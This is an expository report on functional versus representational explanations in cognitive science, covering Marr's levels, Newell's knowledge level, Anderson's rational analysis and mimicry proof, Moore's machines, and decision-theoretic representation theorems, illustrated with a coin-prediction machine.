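# Functional and representational explanations of behaviour: why fit to a rational model does not show internal representation

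## Explaining what a system does and explaining how it does it

Scientists explain the behaviour of people, animals and machines in two broad ways. A functional-level explanation describes the problem a system solves and why its behaviour suits that problem. A representational-level explanation describes the system's internal states that stand for things and the steps that operate on those states. The implementation level, below these, consists of the neurons, gears or electronic circuits that physically hold the states and carry out the steps.

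The neuroscientist David Marr, the computer scientist Allen Newell and the psychologist John R. Anderson gave the distinction between explaining what a system does and explaining how it does it its standard forms between about 1980 and 1990. In much of cognitive science, and now in research on artificial neural networks, researchers build a rational model, which predicts the behaviour that would be optimal given a goal, an environment and limits on computation. They then measure the model's fit, which is how closely its predictions match the system's behaviour. A good fit supports a functional-level explanation of what the system does, but researchers disagree about whether it also supports claims about the system's internals.

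### One prediction, three mechanisms

Suppose a machine watches someone flip a coin. After each flip, it prints the probability that the next flip will land heads, calculated as (h + 1)/(n + 2), where h is the number of heads so far and n is the number of flips. After seven heads in ten flips, it prints 8/12, or about 0.667, which is slightly closer to one half than the observed frequency of 0.7. The shift toward one half is larger with less data. After a single flip that lands heads, the frequency is 1 and the machine prints 2/3.

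Bayes' rule explains why this is a sensible number to print. The rule gives the probability of a hypothesis once some data are in:

P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

P(hypothesis) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the data. P(data | hypothesis) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(hypothesis | data) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the data. Griffiths, Kemp and Tenenbaum's *Bayesian models of cognition* illustrates Bayes' rule with a friend who coughs. Lung cancer would make a cough likely but is rare, and stomach flu is common but seldom makes people cough. A cold is both common and likely to cause a cough, so it has the highest posterior.

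For the coin, the hypotheses are the possible values of its bias θ, the chance of heads on any one flip. Let the prior be uniform, so that every bias between 0 and 1 is equally probable at the start. A particular sequence with h heads and n − h tails has likelihood θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ, and because the prior is flat the posterior is proportional to the same expression. The prediction for the next flip is the average of θ over the posterior:

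P(next flip is heads) = ∫₀¹ θʰ⁺¹(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ dθ ÷ ∫₀¹ θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ dθ

The standard result for integrals of this kind is ∫₀¹ θᵃ(1 − θ)ᵇ dθ = a! b!/(a + b + 1)!. The top integral is therefore (h + 1)!(n − h)!/(n + 2)! and the bottom one is h!(n − h)!/(n + 1)!. Their ratio simplifies to (h + 1)/(n + 2), which statisticians call Laplace's rule of succession. Goldwater points out in *Cognitive Modeling* that the rule has a practical merit, since it gives a probability above zero even to an outcome that has not yet occurred.

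A Bayesian predictor predicts the next observation by averaging over hypotheses, each weighted by its posterior probability. The machine behaves exactly like one, and this is one kind of explanation of its output. For a coin of unknown bias, no other number has a smaller expected squared error, so a well-designed predictor would print this one. This does not explain how the machine produces the number from the flips, and quite different mechanisms could do so.

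The machine might store a distribution over biases. It keeps a grid of 1,001 possible values of θ (0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1), each with the same starting weight. After each toss, it multiplies every weight by the corresponding value of θ if the coin landed heads, or by 1 − θ if it landed tails. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and prints the weighted average of the grid values. The result stays within 0.0005 of the formula, and a finer grid would bring it closer.

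A machine with two counters gives the same answers with far less computation. One counter starts at 1 and counts heads, the other starts at 2 and counts flips, and the machine prints the ratio of heads to flips. Nothing inside it corresponds to any particular value of θ. The starting values have the same effect as the prior. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare course slides (2004), someone who starts with 3 imaginary heads and 3 imaginary tails, and then sees 4 real heads and 6 real tails, predicts heads with probability 7/16, about 44%. If they start with 1,000 of each instead, the same flips give a prediction of 49.95%.

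A lookup table would also work. Someone calculates the answer for every possible sequence of up to ten flips in advance and stores the answers in a table of 2,047 rows. The machine finds the matching row and prints the stored answer, without counting, multiplying or dividing. The drawback is size, since sequences of up to a hundred flips would need about 2.5 × 10³⁰ rows. But if there are never more than ten flips, a person who sees only the printouts has no practical way to tell which machine produced them.

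Now suppose someone announces that the coin comes from a factory that makes only two kinds, one with a bias of 0.2 and one with a bias of 0.8, in equal numbers. The same ten flips have a likelihood of 0.8⁷ × 0.2³ if the bias is 0.8 and 0.2⁷ × 0.8³ if it is 0.2, a ratio of 4⁴, or 256 to 1. The posterior probability that the bias is 0.8 is therefore 256/257, and the best prediction becomes 0.8 × 256/257 + 0.2 × 1/257, or about 0.798.

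The grid machine can reach this number immediately if its weights can be edited. Because the old prior was flat, the weights on 0.8 and 0.2 are already in the ratio 256 to 1. Setting every other weight to zero and rescaling gives 0.798 with no new flips. The counter machine has no comparable part to edit. Changing its starting values would change its prior, but could never produce this one, because a long run of heads drives its ratio towards 1 and the right answer for the new coin never exceeds 0.8. Its counts still hold all the information needed for the new answer, but it doesn't have the formula. In the lookup table, every row is now wrong except those with as many heads as tails, and someone has to recompute the others.

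Psychologists use experiments of this design, called transfer tests, to study human perception. Success is good but not conclusive evidence that the system has a prior it can revise separately from everything else. A designer could have stored a second table for just this factory, although that machine would fail at the next change.

### Marr's three levels

Marr set out his levels in the book *Vision* (1982) and illustrated them with a cash register. The register adds. His explanation of why it adds, rather than multiplies, for example, refers to what shoppers expect and not to how the register works. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and returning an item should cancel its price. Neither the order of the goods nor paying for them in two piles should change the total. Marr took these conditions to define addition, though strictly they also fit some stranger operations, such as the cube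 root of the sum of the cubes. For prices in whole pennies, a further condition that k items at a penny each cost k pence leaves only addition.

The level of representation and algorithm describes how a system does its task. A cash register could hold prices as decimal digits or in binary. With decimal digits, it could add the rightmost column first and carry, but other procedures would produce the same totals. The notation affects which procedures are convenient, but the theory of addition determines neither the notation nor the procedure. At the level of hardware, the digits might be positions of a ten-notched metal wheel or electrical states in a logic circuit (McClamrock, 1991, *Marr's Three Levels*). A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register, using different physical materials. Marr also gave the example of an unbeatable tic-tac-toe machine that two engineers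 built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set.

Marr called the top level "computational theory", and most authors now call it the "computational level". This level leaves out the steps of the computation, though newcomers naturally take the name to refer to them. Anderson (1990), in *The Adaptive Character of Thought*, complained that the term had been no help in understanding Marr, because the level concerns the goals of a computation and the lower levels deal with how to compute. The Brains Blog's *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels* adds that one would describe a system's inputs and outputs in the same way even if it did not work by computation at all. The term "functional level" avoids this confusion.

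The number three can also mislead readers into picturing a system with exactly three layers. McClamrock argues that real systems may have any number of layers of organisation, and that Marr's levels are better understood as kinds of question one can ask about each layer. For example, someone explaining the coin predictor can treat division in the counter machine as a single step, but for someone explaining the machine's divider, division is the problem to solve, and long division is one of several algorithms for it. Cooper and Peebles (2015), in *Beyond Single-Level Accounts*, would also split the top level into "what" and "why", because the two need different support. One can state exactly which function a system computes, whereas an account of why it computes that function usually relies on a background theory such as evolution and tends to be more speculative.

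### Newell's knowledge level and Anderson's rational analysis

Newell (1981), in *The Knowledge Level*, made a similar distinction for computer systems. At the knowledge level, an observer describes an agent by its goals, its possible actions and what it knows, and predicts its behaviour from a single law, the principle of rationality. Under this principle, an agent that knows an action will lead to one of its goals selects that action. Knowledge is whatever the observer has to attribute to the agent for the law to predict its behaviour. Representations belong to the symbol level below, where data structures and processes allow the agent to act as if it had the knowledge.

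Newell insisted that no physical structure inside the agent is its knowledge, and chess shows why. A good player might act on any of endlessly many facts about a position, such as whether the queen can take the pawn, or whether it still could if the bishop moved. A table of all these facts would be infinite, so the player has to generate them as needed.

| Kind of explanation | Marr's term | Nearest term in Newell | In the coin example |
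|---|---|---|---|
| Functional level | Computational theory | Knowledge level | The best prediction for a coin of unknown bias |
| Representational level | Representation and algorithm | Symbol level | The grid, the counters or the table, with the steps that use them |
| Implementation level | Hardware implementation | Register-transfer level and below | Circuits, gears, or pencil and paper |

Before the announcement about the factory, an observer can describe all the coin machines in the same way at the knowledge level, as aiming at accurate predictions and knowing nothing about the coin except the flips so far. After the announcement, this description no longer fits the lookup table, which cannot use the news as an agent with that aim would. Newell expected such failures and called the knowledge level a radically incomplete approximation. We can use it to predict reliably that people can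 find their own bedrooms, but not whether they will remember a telephone number they have just looked up.

Newell's principle includes no notion of a best action. Anderson's approach depends on one. Rational analysis, Anderson's method of building and testing rational models of cognition, starts from the hypothesis that the mind optimises how well behaviour is adapted to its circumstances. Anderson (1988), in *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis*, lists six steps:

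1. State exactly which goals the cognitive system serves.
2. Describe in formal terms the surroundings that have shaped it.
3. Assume as little as possible about what computation costs.
4. Derive the optimal behaviour from the first three steps.
5. Compare the predictions with the experimental literature.
6. If the predictions are off, revise the assumptions and go round again.

Anderson called this a "mechanism-free" way to state a psychological theory, since the assumptions mostly concern the world outside the head. Memory was a leading example. A good memory system should consider memories in order of P, the probability that the present situation calls for them, and stop once P times the loss from missing a needed memory falls below (1 − P) times the loss from retrieving a useless one. To estimate P, Anderson borrowed a statistical model of library loans, in which books differ in popularity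 and demand for each one fades with time. The resulting model predicts the course of forgetting and the power law of practice, a regular curve along which people speed up as they repeat a task.

The power law already had a mechanistic explanation in Soar, a theory of the mind's overall architecture that Newell helped to develop. Soar derives the law from "chunking", a learning process that merges several mental steps into one, and the theory's proponents cited the curve as evidence of chunking. Anderson replied that such signature phenomena reveal a good deal about the world people live in and very little about what is inside their heads. He allowed that chunking might be one of the means by which the mind adapts, but the power law could not establish it.

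Rational analysis also has weaknesses. *The Adaptive Character of Thought* says that a Marr-style argument assumes that the system is solving the problem in question, that the problem has a largely unique best solution, and that something forced the system to adopt it. Step six is also a concern, because a theorist who keeps adjusting the imagined environment can make almost any behaviour look optimal. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, critics have dismissed such models as just-so stories. Anderson and a colleague partly answered this criticism for memory by finding that words recur in *New York Times* headlines in much the pattern that the model assumed. This finding supports the functional-level explanation but gives no evidence about the mechanism.

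### From matching behaviour to internal parts

This report examines the inference that if a system's behaviour matches a rational model with a prior, a likelihood and a posterior, then the system contains these parts in some internal form. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, describe a wider habit of the same kind, in which researchers draw conclusions about the mind and brain from a computational model's performance, or from its resemblance to human behaviour or brain activity. Teaching material contains milder versions. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh's *Computational Cognitive Science* list several reasons for thinking that people represent something like probabilities. One is that people act as if they had degrees of belief, for example when they bet on a coin that may have two heads and has just landed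 heads four times.

The inference is deductively invalid because it affirms the consequent. If the machine stores a distribution over biases, it prints 0.667. But printing 0.667 does not show that it stores a distribution, because the counters and the table produce the same printout. Bayesian Spectacles' *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* gives an everyday example: Socrates is always in a foul mood when he has risen early, but his foul mood does not prove that he rose early.

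Few scientists would claim to be deducing anything, however, and a defender can fairly say that a match is evidence even if it is not proof. How much evidence depends on the rivals. Bayes' rule applies to hypotheses about mechanisms just as it applies to coins:

odds of A over B after the match = odds before × P(match | A) / P(match | B)

The grid and the counters both predict 0.667 with near certainty, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them stay the same, no matter how many such predictions match. But a match does raise a mechanism's probability when rival mechanisms predict something else. A machine that reports plain frequencies would have printed 0.7, so 0.667 is strong evidence against it. The announcement about the factory then helps separate the grid from the counters, which 0.667 could not do. Suppose an investigator gives the grid machine a 95% chance of printing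 0.798 after the announcement and the counter machine a 5% chance, to allow for some hidden extra formula. Seeing 0.798 then multiplies the odds in favour of the grid by 19.

Marr used behavioural evidence in this way. He and Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms for stereo vision, the recovery of depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes. Both solve the same problem, but algorithms tend to fail in different ways when they have too little information. Experiments on human perception ruled out the 1976 algorithm as the brain's method and favoured the 1979 one.

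Behaviour does not always distinguish between competing models. Cooper and Peebles describe simulations from 2003 of people learning to diagnose imaginary patients. Participants asked about symptoms, guessed the disease, got feedback and tried to ask as few questions as possible. A Bayesian model, a model that learned associations and a model that tested one hypothesis after another all reproduced the main effects, but each needed extra assumptions. The Bayesian model needed low starting probabilities for the symptoms and a bias towards confirming questions, the associative model needed strong negative starting links and some noise, and the hypothesis-testing model needed a memory that faded. This is mimicry, in which different internal processes produce the same behaviour. The MIT Encyclopedia of the Cognitive Sciences credits Anderson with the point that infinitely many programs could reproduce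 a given behaviour.

Evidence about mechanism is therefore more likely to come from cases where the rational model makes no prediction or a wrong one. Griffiths and colleagues accept that a rational model is unlikely to predict that a response takes 450 milliseconds. Yet mechanisms that give all the same answers may differ in speed, as do the grid machine, which does a thousand multiplications per flip, and the counter machine, which does a single division. *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) suggests that one good reason to build an optimal model is to find systematic departures from it, which can lead researchers to unknown features of the architecture. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) recommends using Bayesian models in the same way to study AI systems that only roughly approximate Bayesian inference.

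### Internal representations, weights and activations

To ask whether a system contains a model's parts, we can provisionally define an internal representation as an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses because it carries that information. Marr similarly described internal representations as capturing information and making it available for decisions, in a passage quoted in The Information Philosopher's *David Marr*.

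Both halves of the definition matter. Suppose the counter machine runs on a battery that drains a little with every flip. The charge carries information about the number of flips, but the machine does not use that information, so the charge does not represent the number. The heads counter does represent the heads, because its value is used in the division. An intervention, a deliberate change to an internal state, shows the difference. After seven heads in ten flips, the heads counter stands at 8 and the flips counter at 12. Raising the heads counter to 9 raises the printout to 0.75, as if one of the tails had been a head. Replacing the battery with a fresh one leaves the printout unchanged. Whether the two counters together also represent a probability distribution over biases is harder to say. Given the uniform prior, they determine the whole posterior, but the machine uses them only to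 compute one ratio. Some philosophers reject the definition and hold that representing something is just a matter of having the right pattern of behaviour.

In an artificial neural network, the candidates for representations are two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are the strengths of the connections between the network's processing units. Training adjusts them, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the values the units compute while processing a particular input. If a network has learned to output (h + 1)/(n + 2), its activations might contain something like the grid, something like the two counts, or something that resembles neither, and its outputs would be the same in each case.

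## Proofs that different internal representations can produce the same behaviour

The coin machines have quite different internals and the same outputs, but a sceptic might call them contrived. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) offered a general proof, arguing that for almost any theory of how the mind represents something, someone can construct a rival theory with a different representation that predicts exactly the same behaviour.

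The proof came out of a dispute about mental images. Many people say they have to picture a horse to tell whether its knees are higher off the ground than the tip of its tail. Psychologists such as Allan Paivio and Stephen Kosslyn argued that the mind stores this information in a spatial format, somewhat as a picture does. Others, including Zenon Pylyshyn and Anderson himself, argued that the mind stores it as propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false, and uses the same format for what people read and hear. Anderson reviewed the evidence from both camps and found that neither had made its case, because each experiment supported a representation only in combination with assumptions about the processes that used it. The other camp could explain the same result with its own representation by assuming different processes.

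### Anderson's construction

A stored picture or list yields no predictions until someone specifies what the system does with it. Anderson therefore described a model by three processes. Encoding (E) turns a stimulus S into an internal code, transformation (T) turns one code into another, and decoding (D) turns a code into a response. With a single transformation, the response to S is D(T(E(S))).

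Now take a second format, and let f be a one-to-one map that gives each code in the first format its own counterpart in the second. The inverse map, f⁻¹, translates back. The rival model works in the second format and has these processes, where ∘ means that the process on the right happens first:

E* = f∘E,  T* = f∘T∘f⁻¹,  D* = D∘f⁻¹

T* translates a code back into the old format, applies the old transformation and translates the result forward again. When the three processes run in sequence, the translations cancel:

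D*∘T*∘E* = D∘(f⁻¹∘f)∘T∘(f⁻¹∘f)∘E = D∘T∘E

Both models therefore give the same response to every stimulus. This holds for any number of transformations, because applying T* k times is equivalent to applying f∘Tᵏ∘f⁻¹. The rival's code corresponds to the original's code at each step, so the two models also take the same number of steps. If each step takes equally long in both models, their reaction times are also the same.

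The proof requires that the new format preserve every distinction among stimuli that the old one contains, though it may add more, and that f⁻¹ be computable. Anderson thought that nearly all serious theories would meet these conditions. If both encodings are primitive recursive functions, a very large class for which one can bound the amount of computation in advance, one can always translate by undoing one encoding and applying the other.

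The assumption of equal step times seems harder to accept, because a model that translates twice at every step must do more computation. Anderson replied that the rival's components might run faster, and that nobody knew enough about the brain to rule this out. He also pointed out that f∘T∘f⁻¹ only guarantees that a suitable process exists, and a much simpler process may compute the same thing.

For the grid and counter machines, f would turn the readings of the two counters into the corresponding 1,001 weights. If the next flip lands heads, carrying out T* step by step means working out the counts from the weights, adding one to each counter and calculating new weights. The grid machine reaches the same weights without working out the counts, by multiplying each weight by its value of θ and rescaling.

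### Rotating a letter

Anderson's worked example was a 1973 experiment in which Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard showed people a tilted letter, such as an R, and asked whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. People took longer the further the letter was from upright. The natural explanation is that they rotate a mental picture of the letter until it is upright and then compare it with a stored one. Anderson sketched a model of this kind and used his construction to derive a propositional model that mimics it.

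| Part of the model | Picture format | Propositional format |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A matrix of 1s and 0s for filled and empty squares | A list of line segments with their lengths, junctions and angles to an axis |
| Encoding | Copy the display | Parse the display into lines |
| Transformation | Turn the whole matrix by a small angle | Change the angles in the list by the same small amount |
| Decoding | Count how well the squares match the stored letter | Compare the list with the stored list |

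Suppose each step turns the letter by 10 degrees and takes 30 milliseconds. A letter tilted by 60 degrees then needs six steps, or 180 milliseconds, and one tilted by 120 degrees needs twelve steps, or 360 milliseconds. Both models predict these times. Both also distinguish an R from its mirror image, because the two shapes differ in which squares are filled and in the angles on the list.

The propositional model can rotate a letter by adjusting the number for its orientation, since nothing else in the list changes. It doesn't have to follow the recipe literally, which would mean drawing a picture from the list, rotating it and parsing it into lines again, twelve times for the 120-degree letter. Anderson thought that assuming an angle changes slowly in small steps was no more arbitrary than assuming a picture does, and found the propositional version, if anything, more plausible.

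### Objections from both camps

Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) replied in defence of the picture theory. They found the formal proof uninteresting, because adding an operation and its inverse to a theory only makes it more cumbersome. They took the letter example more seriously. In a matrix, shape and orientation are inseparable, so a system that compares a letter with a stored template must first turn the letter upright. A propositional list has a separate entry for orientation. A matching process could ignore that entry and compare only the entries about shape, or correct the angle in one step if it needed to. The picture theory thus gives a reason to expect gradual rotation, while proponents of the propositional theory have to add it to fit the data.

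This is a fair criticism, because a theory that could have fitted any pattern of reaction times gains little support from fitting the observed one. Anderson replied that theorists in this field had seldom derived their predictions rigorously from a representation, and that when they had, the predictions depended on the representation and process together.

Kosslyn and colleagues also proposed testing whether large images rotate more slowly than small ones. Their simulation rotates an image by sweeping through a region of the matrix and moving the points one at a time. Doubling a letter's height and width quadruples the number of squares to sweep, so each step should take longer, and the total extra time should grow with the angle of rotation. A list of line segments has the same length for a large R as for a small one, so rotating a larger letter stored this way should not take longer. They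 reported that data they had collected suggested large images would rotate more slowly.

In a commentary printed with the article by Kosslyn and colleagues, the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth doubted that their prediction about image size followed from the picture format. He expected the brain to transform all the points of an image in parallel and in a fixed time, so size would make no difference. He also noted that Kosslyn and colleagues expected people to examine large images faster. Although Hayes-Roth was a critic of Anderson, his objection to the prediction helps Anderson's case. The prediction comes from combining a matrix with a point-by-point process, and someone could keep the matrix but drop the process.

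Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, mainly disputed the map f, denying that an invertible function must connect the states of rival theories, and held that differences in representation can make a qualitative difference to performance. Kosslyn and colleagues describe an experiment that helps to show when no such function exists. People memorised faces whose eyes were at one of three heights above the mouth, and took longer to scan mentally from mouth to eyes when the gap was larger. A list containing only "the eyes are above the mouth" gives all three faces the same code, so no f⁻¹ can recover the distances, and a model that used this list would wrongly predict equal times. The objection therefore rules out rivals that omit such detail, but not a list that gives the distances in millimetres. Anderson had openly stated the condition that f be invertible, and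 assumed that propositions can capture everything in a picture, which Kosslyn had accepted in earlier work.

Errors raise a similar issue. On a coarse matrix, O and Q might differ by a single square, and a system that counts matching squares would often confuse them. A list that records the Q's tail as a separate line would make the confusion less likely. Anderson acknowledged that the two decoding processes would need careful adjustment to produce the same similarity judgements for very similar stimuli. His theorem guarantees that this adjustment is possible, but it requires building the matrix's confusions into the list solely to make the two match.

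Pylyshyn, who agreed with Anderson about propositions, also rejected the proof in a 1979 critique. His *Rules and Representations* (1988) restates the objection using two kinds of equivalence. Two models are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also do so by the same steps. Suppose one model predicts reaction times because it performs more operations on harder problems, while another gives the same answers but calculates the right delay from an equation. Pylyshyn argues that psychologists would prefer the first without hesitation, because they treat time as a sign of the amount of processing. He adds that a claim about internal steps can be true or false even when nobody yet knows how to test it.

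Saul Sternberg's 1966 memory experiments illustrate how much investigators can learn from timing. Buller recounts in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* that Sternberg showed people between one and six digits for 1.2 seconds, waited two seconds and then asked whether a particular digit had been among them. Reaction times rose in proportion to the length of the list, which suggests that people check the digits one after another. But the times did not depend on where in the list the digit had been. If people had stopped when they found the digit, they would have answered sooner for early digits, so they seemed to go through the whole list every time.

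The results also fit a mechanism in which people check all the digits at once with a fixed total capacity. With six digits, each gets a sixth of the capacity and takes six times as long as a single digit would, so the time to finish again rises in proportion to the length of the list. Anderson cited work by James Townsend on this choice between serial and parallel processing as another case in which behaviour is not enough to identify the mechanism.

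Buller points out that all such timing arguments assume a given computational step takes a predictable time in the brain. Only then can reaction times help to choose among algorithms that give the same answers. The assumption requires each type of step to correspond to a type of brain state. If the brain could carry out "rotate by 10 degrees" in many physically different ways, at different speeds, we could not infer the number of steps from the reaction time. Timing evidence can therefore distinguish between mechanisms, but the inference depends partly on an assumption about the brain's hardware.

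### Parsimony, efficiency and the brain

Anderson never said that the choice between representations was beyond all evidence. He considered several further criteria and gave each some weight.

Parsimony might show whether the mind has one format or two. A single propositional format needs only one set of laws for visual and verbal information. If experiments kept finding different laws for the two, a propositional theorist could explain each result with a special process, but these would accumulate until the theory was no longer credible. Kosslyn and colleagues describe experiments that challenge propositional theories in this way. One theory held that scanning across a mental image means following links in a network, and that distant objects are more links apart. In their test, people scanned three different distances, with zero, one or two letters in between. Scanning times rose with distance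 and, separately, with the number of letters. A theorist could save the network by adding empty links in proportion to distance, but the network would then begin to resemble a map.

Anderson thought efficiency favoured the opposite view. INTERLISP, a programming language of the time, had lists for symbolic structures, arrays for spatial data and strings for sequences, because a language with only lists handled spatial data and sequences slowly. Evolution might have favoured several specialised formats for the same reason. A propositional system that mimicked them would sometimes have to work more slowly than it could, which seems an implausible design for a mind. But Buller notes that Sternberg's results suggest the brain does not always use the most efficient procedure. Anderson also did not expect either criterion to reveal what the formats were. They might show that visual and verbal information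 have different codes without showing that one of them is pictorial.

Anderson's conclusion carries the proviso "barring decisive physiological data". He would have accepted a picture-like representation if someone had opened a brain and found a grid of activity matching a picture of an object, but he thought such data unlikely. The indirect evidence of the 1970s did not decide the matter. For example, damage to the right half of the brain tends to impair spatial tasks, but that half might store propositions about visual things, or it might hold the procedures for spatial tasks without any special store.

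Anderson's strongest claim, that behavioural data cannot decide the nature of a representation, is therefore true only if theorists can freely choose the processes and their speeds. Once they accept independent limits on these, behaviour can rule out many combinations of representation and process. The proof does show that behaviour tests a representation only together with the processes that use it. Anyone who infers from a pattern of responses that a system contains a picture or a probability distribution also has to defend an account of how the system uses it.

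### Moore's machines

The mathematician Edward Moore had studied a simpler version of the problem in 1956, in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*. His machines have a finite number of states. Each input moves the machine to a new state, and its current state determines its output. An experimenter can choose inputs and read outputs but cannot look inside the machine. Two machines are behaviourally equivalent if no sequence of inputs makes their outputs differ.

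Consider two boxes, each with a button and a lamp that is off at the start. The first box has two states, "even" and "odd". Each press switches between them, and the lamp is on in "odd". The second box has four states, numbered 0 to 3, and starts in 0. Each press moves it to the next state, and from 3 it returns to 0. Its lamp is on in states 1 and 3. In both boxes, repeated presses turn the lamp on, off, on, off, and so on. But the first box keeps track only of whether the number of presses is even or odd, while the second keeps the remainder when that number is divided by four.

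Moore proved that if a machine can get from any of its states to any other, exactly one equivalent machine has the fewest states, apart from the names of the states. For the boxes, this is the two-state machine, which we get by merging states 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 in the four-state machine. Given an upper limit on the number of states, a finite experiment can identify this smallest machine. Without a limit, no finite experiment can, because a larger machine might behave differently on the next press. Even when experiments on inputs and outputs identify the behaviour completely, an experimenter who assumes that the box contains the smallest machine will be wrong about the four-state box.

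The boxes also go beyond Anderson's construction, because they behave identically without the translation he required. That translation does not exist because the two-state format loses distinctions that the four-state format makes, but those distinctions never affect the lamp. The coin predictor's lookup table shrinks in the same way. The order of the flips never affects a later printout, so merging the rows with the same numbers of heads and flips reduces the 2,047 rows to 66 states, which are the two counters' possible readings.

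### Equal probability reports, different abilities

Anderson's and Moore's results concern systems that agree in everything they do. Researchers usually observe much less of a system's behaviour, often only one kind of response. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, proves that two systems can report the same probabilities after every possible body of evidence and still differ in what they can do with those probabilities.

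The task has a hidden setting θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Given an input x, also 0 or 1, the correct answer is x if θ is 0 and the opposite of x if θ is 1. One example with its correct answer reveals θ. For instance, if the input is 0 and the correct answer is 1, θ must be 1.

Systems A and B each hold a number p, the posterior probability that θ is 1. It starts at one half, and Bayes' rule moves it to 0 or 1 after the first example. When asked for the probability that θ is 1, both systems report p, so their reports always agree. They differ in how they classify a new input. A flips the input if p is 1, but B returns it unchanged whatever p is. A is always right, while B is always right if θ is 0 and always wrong if θ is 1.

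Wu accepts that B may be implausible as a competent reasoner, but argues that excluding it for that reason assumes that the system uses its posterior to classify, which is the point in question. The proof does not count against a full Bayesian decision model, which also specifies the available actions, the loss from each and a rule for choosing. Such a model does predict how A classifies, but its decision rule is a further assumption that agreement between probability reports does not support.

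The provisional definition of an internal representation requires the system to use the information. B uses p for its reports but not for its classifications, so under this definition, whether p counts as a representation of θ depends on the task.

In a companion result about learning, systems C and D again report identical probabilities, but both classify by consulting a separate memory bit, which starts at 0. After an example, C writes the value of θ into the bit and D leaves it unchanged. If an experimenter sets the bit to the correct value, both classify perfectly. If they have to learn the value from the example, C still classifies perfectly, but D is right only when θ is 0, which is half the time. A test that supplies the correct value therefore cannot show whether a system can learn it.

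Unlike Moore's boxes, A and B are easy to tell apart, since a single classification is enough when θ is 1. Wu generalises from this that a set of observations identifies a capacity if any two admissible systems that produce the same observations also share the capacity. Whether this holds depends on what the experimenter observes and which systems count as admissible. It is therefore sometimes possible to learn about internals from behaviour, but not from an experiment that does not rule out rivals like B.

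### Modelling the environment instead

Anderson answered Hayes-Roth and Pylyshyn in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979), but the question of what psychologists should do about the problem remained. In 1978 he was inclined to build one model that accounted for the data and not worry about its equivalents. Such a model can still be refuted, and refuting it refutes every model that makes the same predictions. No theory of imagery at the time came close to accounting for the known results, so building even one such model was an ambitious goal.

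In *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), Anderson still held that behavioural data cannot identify the mechanism, but his answer to the problem had changed. He now proposed rational analysis, which bases a theory on things a psychologist can examine directly, namely the goal that a person's behaviour serves and the structure of the environment. Psychologists could check the memory model against newspaper headlines, but they could not inspect the codes in which memory stores words. A prediction derived from the goal and the environment is also the same for every mechanism that produces the optimal behaviour, so the theorist does not have to choose between them.

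## Theorems that infer beliefs, goals and world models from choices

Rational analysis starts from a goal and an environment and works out how a system should behave. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have also worked in the opposite direction, proving theorems about when an observer can recover a system's beliefs, goals or knowledge of the environment from its choices.

### Utilities and probabilities as summaries of choices

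In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a proof about choices between lotteries, which are options with known probabilities. They made four assumptions about a person's preferences:

- The person can compare any two lotteries.
- Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
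- Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not reverse the preference between them.

If these hold, an observer can give each outcome a number, its utility, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Suppose someone is indifferent between £40 for certain and a coin flip for £100 or nothing. If we set the utility of nothing at 0 and of £100 at 1, the utility of £40 must be 0.5. This number summarises the person's choice, and we assigned it without looking for a matching quantity in their head.

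The statistician Leonard Savage extended the method in 1954 to cases where nobody supplies the probabilities. If someone would rather bet on rain than on a fair coin landing heads, for the same prize, Savage's method gives rain a probability above one half. Savage derived both a utility function and a unique probability for every event from preferences that satisfy a longer list of axioms.

Decision theorists call these results representation theorems, but "representation" here means a mathematical description of preferences, not an internal state. The Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* explains that expected utility is a standard for assessing the results of a decision procedure, not the procedure itself, and that people can meet the standard without having the concept of expected utility. Someone who acts from habit can satisfy the axioms if their habits are consistent.

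Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that an observer may be able to assign beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts purely at random. For instance, we could say the agent believes that all its actions have the same effects. Every action then has the same expected utility, so a random choice is never a mistake. This description fits the agent's behaviour perfectly, but the agent did not need to learn anything about its environment.

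### The trade-off between prior and loss

Savage's probabilities are unique only if an outcome is worth the same whatever else happens. Suppose a football fan would rather receive £10 if their team loses than if it wins. The fan may think a loss more likely, or may want the money more after a loss.

The mathematics is easiest to see with losses instead of utilities. Let θ be the unknown state of the world, π(θ) the prior, p(x | θ) the likelihood of data x, and L(θ, a) the loss from taking action a when the state is θ. The best action after seeing x is the one with the smallest value of

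Σ π(θ) p(x | θ) L(θ, a),

where the sum runs over all values of θ. (Dividing by the probability of x would give the expected loss itself, but would not change which action is best.) The prior and the loss appear only as a product. We can therefore choose any positive function g(θ), multiply the prior by it and divide the loss by it:

π′(θ) = g(θ) π(θ) / Z,  L′(θ, a) = L(θ, a) / g(θ)

Here Z is the sum of g(θ) π(θ), which makes the new prior add up to 1. The g cancels in the new sum, leaving the old sum divided by Z. Z is the same for every action, so the ranking of actions does not change, whatever the data.

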